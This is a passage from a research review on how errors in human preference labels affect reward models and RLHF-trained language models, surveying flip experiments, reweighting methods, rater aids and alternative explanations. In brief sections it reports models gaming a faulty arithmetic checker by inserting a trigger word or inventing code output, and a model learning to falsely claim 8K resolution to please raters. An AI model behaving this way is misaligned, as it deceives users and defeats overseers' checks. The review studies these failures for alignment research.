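Researchers who only observe raters struggle to separate the effect of mistakes from the effects of things that occur alongside them, such as difficult questions or unusual answers. They can avoid this problem by changing a known share of labels they trust and training a separate model on each version. The answers, the starting model and the training method stay the same, so a consistent difference between the trained models must come from the labels.

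These experiments test how label errors affect the reward and then the model's behaviour. Because the researchers choose the pattern and frequency of the errors, the experiments do not show that people with limited time or attention would make errors in the same pattern or as often.

### How many random flips can training tolerate?

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies. The researchers made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often its new answers outscored those of the starting model.

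At error rates up to 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Random flips pull every vote share towards 50%. If a share ρ of labels flips, the lead of the better answer shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its original size, so an 88% vote becomes 65% when ρ is 30%. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of 1 − 2ρ. Compared with no flips, it is about 1.6 times as high with 10% flips, 6 times with 30% and 100 times with 45%. The better answer stays ahead at all these rates, but as flips increase, a dataset of fixed size eventually becomes too small to show it.

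Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried two kinds of noise in which most mistakes fall on pairs with similar scores. These did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same error rate, but were easier to remedy. Discarding the closest pairs improved the trained model even when it removed over half the data. This filter did not help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also relied on the 11-billion-parameter model's scores, which a developer would not have.

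Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found a similar decline in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons and had a separate reward model judge the results. The version trained with 10% of the labels flipped won 45.9% of the time against the version trained on the original labels. This fell to 41.7% with 20% flipped and 34.5% with 30%.

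The true error rates in such experiments may be higher than the stated ones, because existing labels already contain mistakes. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random leaves 38% wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, at 39%, although some of this may be reasonable disagreement.

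Training with automatic checks can sometimes tolerate more errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such checks. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. However, its errors were not random, because it used a model's own wrong answers as false answer keys. Tolerance evidently depends on the model and on how the errors arise, so no single percentage of bad labels is safe.

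### When three labels in four favour the biased answer

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues tested errors that all lean in the same direction, using questions designed to trigger known cognitive biases. In a classic example, people read that Linda is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

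The main dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one that best fits the bias, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the labels. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to tune Mistral 7B, which had answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this tuning.

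The tuned model got 47.9% of 2,900 unseen questions right when trained with one biased label for each correct one, and 1.8% right with three biased labels for each correct one. In the second case, a model that matched the labels' proportion of correct answers would have been right 25% of the time, so training amplified the error in the labels.

The reweighting formula explains why. A reward model that fits labels favouring the biased answer three to one scores that answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 42.4% of answers are correct at the start, an optimisation strength λ of 1 would reduce that share to about 20%, and a λ of 3.4 would reduce it to 1.8%. The KL penalty in this experiment had a weight of 0.04, equivalent to a λ of 25. If training had reached the ideal policy, about one answer in a trillion would have been correct. Training stopped far short of that, but it was easily strong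 enough to make the model give the biased answer almost always, when only three in four labels favoured it.

The training algorithm probably added to the effect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so a small gap can change the policy as much as a large one. A slim majority of biased labels might therefore have done similar damage, but the experiment tested no fixed ratio between one-to-one and three-to-one. Raising the ratio to five-to-one left the result at 1.8%.

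Most labels on every question favoured the biased answer, and the error rate was 75% throughout. Flipping 75% of correct labels at random would have produced much the same dataset. The experiment therefore shows how completely a policy can adopt a wrong answer that most labels favour, but not that directional errors do more harm than random errors at the same rate.

### Lowering β for suspect labels

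Horter and colleagues' remedy is to give each label its own β, which is lower if the chosen answer looks biased. They ask another language model how likely this is, call its estimate D, and set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

They used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 on the main dataset, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Giving labels different values of β can reverse the majority. When a reward model starts with equal scores for two answers, each label shifts the scores toward the answer it marks as better, in proportion to its β. One correct label therefore outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as theirs. Lowering β equally for every label can't reverse the majority, and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all left accuracy at about 1.7%.

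The judging model also has to be right often enough. Suppose it gives correct labels a β of 0.95 and biased labels 0.05 when it is right, and swaps these values when it is wrong. If the reward model pools similar questions, correct answers score higher only when the judge's accuracy exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers, ordinary training | Correct answers, variable β | Judge accuracy needed in this illustration |
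|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 50% |
| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | 78% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | 87% |

The results for individual biases fit this pattern. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. Accuracy rose by at most one point on the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the adjusted weights still helped more than they harmed on average, so they consider the method fairly insensitive to the judge's mistakes. But they did not retrain the model with the noisier scores, and a small average benefit may not be enough to overturn a three-to-one majority of biased labels.

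The one-to-one result suggests that most of the useful information came from the judge. With equal shares, the two labels on each question cancel out and give no information about which answer is correct. The trained model still reached 82.7%, almost the same as the judge's accuracy of 82.2% on validation questions. A natural comparison would be to train on the judge's verdicts alone.

The researchers also corrected the judge. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which it tended to pick the wrong side, and reversed its scores for those biases. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers. A developer would need similar information about real raters' errors.

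Lowering β for difficult questions, rather than for suspect labels, did not work. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, a version that set β only by whether the question invited bias got 9.4% right, no better than ordinary training at 9.9%. It gave the correct and biased labels on a question the same β, so it did not change which label was in the majority. A β lowered for suspect labels is therefore different from the attention multiplier in Xing's theory, which applies to a pair of answers. A developer who knew only that raters find a pair hard would still not know which labels to distrust.

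### Would hurried people produce these labels?

Horter and colleagues' main experiment used no human raters, and nobody has measured whether hurried raters would choose the biased answer 75% of the time on these questions. They might on some, since most people get the Linda problem wrong even without time pressure. But an ordinary preference dataset contains few questions like that, and raters usually pick the better answer more than half the time. The model also had to answer only A or B, whereas full written answers can change in many other ways.

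Random flips are no better as a substitute, because using them assumes that people are equally likely to err on every pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that errors caused by raters' working conditions would concentrate on certain requests. Some experiments partly reproduce this pattern by making the chance of a flip depend on the item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) did this and found that DPO was among the methods that deteriorated fastest as the share of flips rose.

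A more realistic experiment would copy the pattern of errors that people make under a real time limit. In the headline study by Sultan and colleagues, a time limit raised the error rate by about three percentage points. If errors in preference labels rose by the same amount and were spread at random, Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the win rate would fall by only about two points. The same increase could do far more damage if the errors fell on one kind of answer and made most of the labels for it wrong.

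### Trusted labels, or the raters' own record

Luo and colleagues' own method needs no trusted labels. It first trains a model normally, then reduces the weight of labels that this model strongly contradicts. At every flip rate, the resulting models won 53% to 55% of comparisons with the one trained on the original labels. The method also won 52.8% with no added flips, so part of the gain was unrelated to them. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others.

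It is hard to tell from a single label whether it has been flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a pair on which careful raters would choose the better answer 73% of the time, even the best possible detector would be wrong 27% of the time if flipped and correct labels were equally common. Their method also needs a first model that is roughly right. If the labels were like Horter and colleagues' three-to-one set, the first model would learn the bias, and the method would then treat the correct labels as suspect.

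A few trusted labels can provide a better starting point. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and corrupted the rest, at a rate that depended on the item. Each label marked a single answer as good (1) or bad (0). Their method estimates two error rates for every answer: μ, the chance that raters mark it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. It learns these rates by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar text. The correction is

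corrected label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. A truly good answer then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a truly bad one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, so the errors cancel on average.

On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels predicted the clean test labels worse than a constant guess (R² of −0.19). CleanRM reached an R² of 0.34, while a version of it that assumed the same error rate for every answer reached 0.10. The best competing method without trusted labels reached 0.29, so most of the improvement did not require trusted labels.

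The corrected reward also changed how trained models behaved. Qwen3-8B was trained against reward models built on safety ratings, then tested on HarmBench, which measures how models handle harmful requests. It scored 0.67 with the uncorrected reward and 0.79 with CleanRM. The ranking was the same on two other safety tests and with a second model. Pan and colleagues don't report this test for a reward trained entirely on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage the correction repaired.

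The method assumes that μ and ν add up to less than 1 for every answer, which means that the average of the two error rates is below 50%. Raters who were wrong 75% of the time in both directions would violate this assumption, because the sum would be 1.5. The trusted labels must also be more accurate than the ordinary ones. In this experiment they were the original labels, but a developer would have to obtain them from people with more time or expertise, and the method would not correct any misconception those people shared with ordinary raters.

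Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used existing comparisons that several people had judged, without adding errors. To estimate each rater's reliability, their algorithm guesses the true preference on each pair from those judgements, measures how often each rater matches the guesses, and uses the result to improve them. It repeats these steps until the guesses stabilise. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the more reliable raters agree.

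On 10,461 comparisons judged by 227 raters, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B against a fixed GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. Qwen2.5-7B with DPO gained less, and its score on a second benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also classified 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple voting. Removing the reliability estimates but keeping the weights eliminated nearly all the gain, so choosing labels better seems to have mattered more than the weights.

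The experiment used real judgements, so it avoids the problem of invented errors. However, it has no independent record of the right answers, and Huang and colleagues measure reliability by agreement with a consensus. Like other reliability weights, their method can therefore penalise the few raters who check the facts.

### Random and directional errors side by side

Three studies each tested random and systematic labelling errors in the same setting. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depended on several features, then flipped labels either at random or according to a feature that should not have mattered.

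Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty automatic checker. In one condition the checker made random errors, and in others it rewarded any answer that contained a certain word.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used human comparisons on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". It either replaced labels at random or moved them by one level, as a badly calibrated rater might.

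| Study | Random error | Directional error |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 10–40% of labels flipped | Learned preference pointed 22° away from the true one (9° with correct labels) | 34° away |
| Egashira and colleagues | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy | From slower learning to almost no correct answers |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | No loss with 25% of labels replaced, gradual losses beyond that | Almost no loss, even with every label moved |

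The last row shows that directional errors are not always worse. That reward model learned the boundaries between levels, so it could adjust for a consistent shift. The shift also did not favour any particular kind of answer, so the policy had nothing to exploit.

The feature-based flips in Luo and colleagues' simulation did favour one kind of answer, and they were harder to correct. The researchers' method reduced the error only from 34° to 32°.

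In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the damage depended on what the model had to do to get wrong answers rewarded. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. It soon received full reward whether or not it was right, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes because the model changed how often the errors occurred, which it could not do when errors were random.

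Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format did little lasting harm, because the model learned to avoid the format. This finding does not fully apply to preference labels, because a rater who unfairly rejects one answer in a comparison also rewards the other, whatever its faults.

None of these studies trained language models on two versions of a dataset, one with a quarter of its labels flipped at random and the other with the same number flipped on one kind of pair. That comparison would be the most informative about human raters. With random flips, the labels would still favour the better answer three to one on every kind of pair. But if the pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident made up a quarter of the data and all the flips fell on them, the labels would favour the worse answer in every one of those pairs.

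## Do more time, help or better questions make raters' feedback more faithful?

If raters err because they lack time, attention or information, giving them more of these should bring their labels closer to their considered preferences, and models trained on the new labels should behave better. Many experiments have tested whether such changes improve raters' judgements, but few have also trained a model on the resulting labels.

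### More time

No study appears to have given two groups of raters different amounts of time, trained a language model on each group's labels and compared how the models behave. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, came closest. They told workers to spend one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison between two answers. They trained Llama 3 70B to imitate the written answers, then applied DPO with 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. The model's answers improved quickly and then stopped improving when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, and improved slowly when it was strong.

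No group had longer to compare answers, so it is unclear whether haste explains why progress stopped. Ye and colleagues did vary the quality of comparisons in a simulation, with small models standing in for raters on mathematics problems. DPO worked best with a weak penalty when the comparisons were perfect, but when they were unreliable, a weak penalty made the model worse and DPO helped only within a narrow range of stronger penalties. The results with hurried people looked more like the simulation with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people can compare answers to everyday instructions fairly well in under a minute.

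Hurried comparisons also improved the model more when they were used to replace training examples than when they were used for DPO. Ye and colleagues asked workers to compare human-written examples with the model's alternatives, replaced up to 10% of the examples in each round, and retrained the model from scratch. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation instead.

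Extra time can also change the standard that people apply. In an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, described in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. An ambulance in a park that bans vehicles breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, so a hurried rater might excuse it and a slower one might not. It isn't obvious which judgement the developer should want.

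Some answers are so hard to judge that giving raters more time doesn't help much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with full information and extended time.

### Help from another model

Early results on AI help were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered hard questions better than either the assistant alone or people without help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions if the conversation went beyond one exchange. The successful participants may simply have answered what they knew and copied the assistant on the rest, a strategy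 that stops working once the assistant can answer every question that they can.

Written critiques had a similar limit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out flaws in answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the assistant's direct answer was right on three of the four. People spent about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after using the assistant, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers. They chose correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong, but their overall score implies that they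 chose incorrectly in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

Half the participants first read the assistant's arguments for both options. They did better on the questions where its direct answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. A possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

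Jain and colleagues got better results by giving people only the cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. Careful raters had already marked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. People judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

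| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people judging the unsure cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | about 85% (implied by the overall figure) |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. As they gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

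These figures also show that rater errors can average out poorly. A single person was right 75.1% of the time. If five people were each right at that rate on every sentence and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time, so many of the mistakes must have fallen on the same sentences.

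AI help could make this worse even while it reduces the total number of errors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. If they all defer to the same assistant, they all repeat its mistakes, and a reward model can learn those mistakes as a pattern. An assistant trained on data similar to the policy's may also miss the errors the policy tends to make. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that knowledge workers increasingly pass their tasks to chatbots, so some raters may already be relying on AI without the developer's knowledge.

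Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would behave better.

### Letting raters see the consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the need to predict by simulating the user's next action and its outcome before asking for a judgement. In their simulated shop, a purchase that lacked a required feature was worth −1, buying nothing 0, and a suitable purchase up to 1, depending on its price.

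They trained Llama 2 7B on each kind of feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose while the true value to users fell below zero. With feedback given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction ratings also rose, and the true value rose above zero. The first model's answers falsely described televisions as having 8K resolution, while the second model's answers correctly stated that none of them did.

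This experiment traces how a change in what raters know affects a trained model's behaviour, but the raters were a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulated outcomes contain errors, because the model cannot improve an outcome by making false promises about it. This removes a reason to mislead but does not prevent honest mistakes. If the model wrongly says that a television has 8K resolution and the simulator makes the same error, the simulated buyer will still be satisfied.

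### Teaching raters to judge as the formula assumes

Developers usually adapt the formula to the raters, but they can also influence raters to choose as the formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between clips of a vehicle crossing a grid and tried to make their choices follow a particular measure.

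Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and the goal is some way off. One clip shows three moves towards the goal, and the other shows three moves away from it that collect two coins. The second clip has the higher partial return, the points earned within the clip, because it scores −1 and the first scores −3. The first clip is better on regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones, because the second clip's detour adds six moves to the journey and gains only two coins.

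Everyone learned the scoring rules beforehand, so the researchers knew what the raters were supposed to value. They tried three interventions:

- Displaying one of the measures beside each clip, with about 40 people per group, moved choices towards that measure in both cases.
- Training people to calculate a measure, with ten per group, also worked for both. When people then rated clips from a different game, only the training in partial return still had a reliable effect on their choices. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, so the researchers suspect fatigue.
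- Changing the question, with nine per group, had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect.

In another test, on a grid with random tunnels, a question designed to encourage a third measure reliably moved raters' choices towards regret instead. The wording of a question can therefore change labels in ways the developer did not intend.

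Rewards learned from the influenced choices usually led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from ordinary choices. The exception was training people in partial return on the original grid. Their choices fitted the formula better, but the learned reward performed comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a limit on what such choices can reveal.

A deeper objection to teaching people to fit a formula is that the training can override their own judgement. Untrained people's choices were already closer to regret than to partial return, so teaching them partial return meant teaching them to ignore consequences they would normally have considered. Similarly, a developer could train raters to count only factual errors. Their labels would be more consistent, but would reflect the developer's standard rather than their own. That is acceptable if raters are meant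 to apply the developer's judgement, but not if they are meant to represent the public's.

The experiment also did not involve language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that partial return and regret largely coincide when a model gives a single answer, so they expect their methods to matter more for models that carry out long tasks.

### What raters believe the model can do

A shortcut along a cliff is a good route only for a skilled driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take skill into account when they compare behaviour. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car handle traffic well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster drive and one that left more room for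 error.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so the result may not apply to less certain judgements.

Dandekar and colleagues also showed in a simulated grid that wrong beliefs can harm the trained policy. When the agent made half its moves at random, it averaged −7.4 points if the simulated raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed perfect control. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. In an idealised setting, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the policy's total reward by at most

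δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times the original misjudgement.

One suggestion is to tell raters about a model's known weaknesses, or to show them its current behaviour between rounds of training. Either would give raters information they lack, but a video of one unusual failure could also mislead them.

### Checks borrowed from surveys

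Survey researchers have long dealt with people who answer questions without having a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building some of survey researchers' checks into preference datasets. Each check detects only some problems.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item days later | Answers with no stable view behind them | A mistake the rater makes every time |
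| Reword an item without changing its meaning | Views that depend on the wording | An error that both wordings produce |
| Reverse the order of the answers | A habit of choosing by position | A preference for length or a confident tone |
| Offer "don't know" | Choices made only because the form requires one | Confident mistakes |

None of these checks can show whether raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, both can still be consistent. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or testing whether items work differently across groups.

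*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example of the first check, in which ten raters compared the same answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this rate would be expected if raters had a usual choice on each pair and made it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Choices marked "slightly better" were the least stable, so the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. This removes noise but may also remove important cases, because raters could mark a response "slightly better" when they barely notice a large difference, such as a wrong notice period deep in a lease.

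Tired raters may choose a "don't know" option to avoid checking the answers. A developer could test for this by giving some raters more time. If those raters choose "don't know" less often and pick the better answer more often, the raters without extra time probably chose it because they were short of time rather than because they had no opinion.

Asking raters to explain their choices is less reliable than it sounds. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences. A rater who misses the swap could then justify a choice they never made. The paper suggests, as a direction for future practice, having raters state their criteria before they choose.

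More detailed questions need not take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for only choosing between the answers. Reading the two long answers probably took most of that time. A model then rewrote the disliked passages, so each original pair yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs. Raters could still miss faults, or mark fewer of them to save effort.

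Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. It is not yet known whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces better reward models.

### Allowing for unreliable feedback

Developers who cannot improve the feedback can try to allow for its weaknesses. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, 2024) adjust the Bradley–Terry formula according to how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preference. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the signals they use include clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of how difficult the comparison is. Preference models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with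 existing methods.

If the signals suggest that raters hardly checked the answers, the adjusted formula turns a nearly even vote into a large reward gap. That would be right if raters had barely noticed a large difference, but if they chose the worse answer because it was smoother, the formula would give that answer a much higher reward than the better one.

A reward model that pools many pairs has some protection against this, because labels with a low β have less influence on it. It learns more from pairs where raters could easily check the facts, and can apply the weight it learns there to harder pairs. This could explain why factual accuracy gained weight, but the transfer works only if errors that are easy to spot resemble those that are hard to spot.

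The signals are ambiguous, since a rater who spends a long time on a pair may be careful or confused. Judging reliability by difficulty also lowers β for correct and mistaken labels alike, a weakness that Horter and colleagues found in their own test.

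## Could something other than limited judgement explain the deviations?

More time and better information can improve labels only if raters lacked them. A trained model could also depart from what people want because people want different things, because training distorts a sound reward, or because the behaviour was present before any rater saw an answer. Each explanation predicts a different effect from giving raters longer to think.

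### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less.

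Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 point less to 80% of customers and 20 points more to the other 20%. The average customer gains 3.2 points, but every customer correctly votes for their own interests, so four out of five vote against mentioning the grant. A reward model that fits those votes scores answers without it 1.4 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the others. The same rule produced the three-answer reversal in Xing's example. Borda count largely ignores how much each person cares, and no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking still matches the order of average benefit if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. The grant example doesn't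 meet this condition, because people differ much more about one answer than about the other.

The effect also appears in real data. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. Different instructions are enough to explain the gap between 3.7% and 25.1%, even if no rater was careless.

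Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end. This reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. However, a wide range could reflect either conflicting values or hurried reading, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational choices as another kind of hidden context. Asking the same people again with more time would help separate the two, since differences due to haste should shrink while differences in values should persist between the same people.

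In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers against 21 principles, then selected the pairs where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Human labels went against the principles on 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and on 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Differences in how raters weighed the 21 principles would not explain these choices, because the principles did not conflict. But the raters may have cared about something not on the list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles, so the percentages are not error rates.

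### Can training distort a perfect reward?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF would misrepresent people's preferences even with a perfect reward model. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which carries that model's biases into the trained model.

Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reward model captures this exactly. The starting model suggests tea only 10% of the time. With an optimisation strength λ of 1, the reweighting formula gives

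chance of tea = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14%

If the starting model had suggested tea 90% of the time, the trained model would suggest it 93% of the time. The trained model matches the 60% preference only if the starting model was evenly split.

Stronger optimisation shifts the model's answers from those of the starting model towards the majority's choice. For the model that starts at 10%, a λ of 5 gives tea 46% of the time and a λ of 20 gives it 99.7% of the time, so the model almost never answers coffee, the minority's choice. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of a minority preference. They focus on the case where the starting model already gives one answer a probability close to zero.

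Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and makes the ideal policy reproduce the vote shares. A practical version reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% in Llama 2 7B and 41% in the smaller OPT-1.3B. However, this measure compares the probabilities of two exact texts, and a long text is usually less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses. They suspect that length explains why the starting models so often gave one text in a pair nearly all the probability. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that minority opinions disappeared.

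It is reasonable for a model to match the split in raters' votes when their tastes differ, but not when some of them are mistaken. If 40% of people like coffee, the model can reasonably suggest it 40% of the time. But if 27% of raters choose a lease summary with the wrong notice period, tenants don't want the model to give the wrong period 27% of the time.

Preference collapse is also a poor explanation for training that makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. With two possible answers, a correct reward always moves the odds towards the better one, so the worse answer can remain too common but cannot become more common than it was before. The argument holds less strictly with many answers, because a mediocre answer can gain at the expense of a worse one. A developer could test for preference collapse by keeping the labels fixed and changing the starting model or λ. If the method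 is responsible, the deviation will change with them, and careful labels will not remove it.

### Were the biases there before the raters?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the same two sets of instructions with example answers. They then measured 32 cognitive biases with pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

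Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means heavy overlap, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both groupings were weak, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

Instruction training also changed the biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after instruction training, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to later training, although OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. The experiment used no preference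 labels, so it cannot measure what raters' comparisons add.

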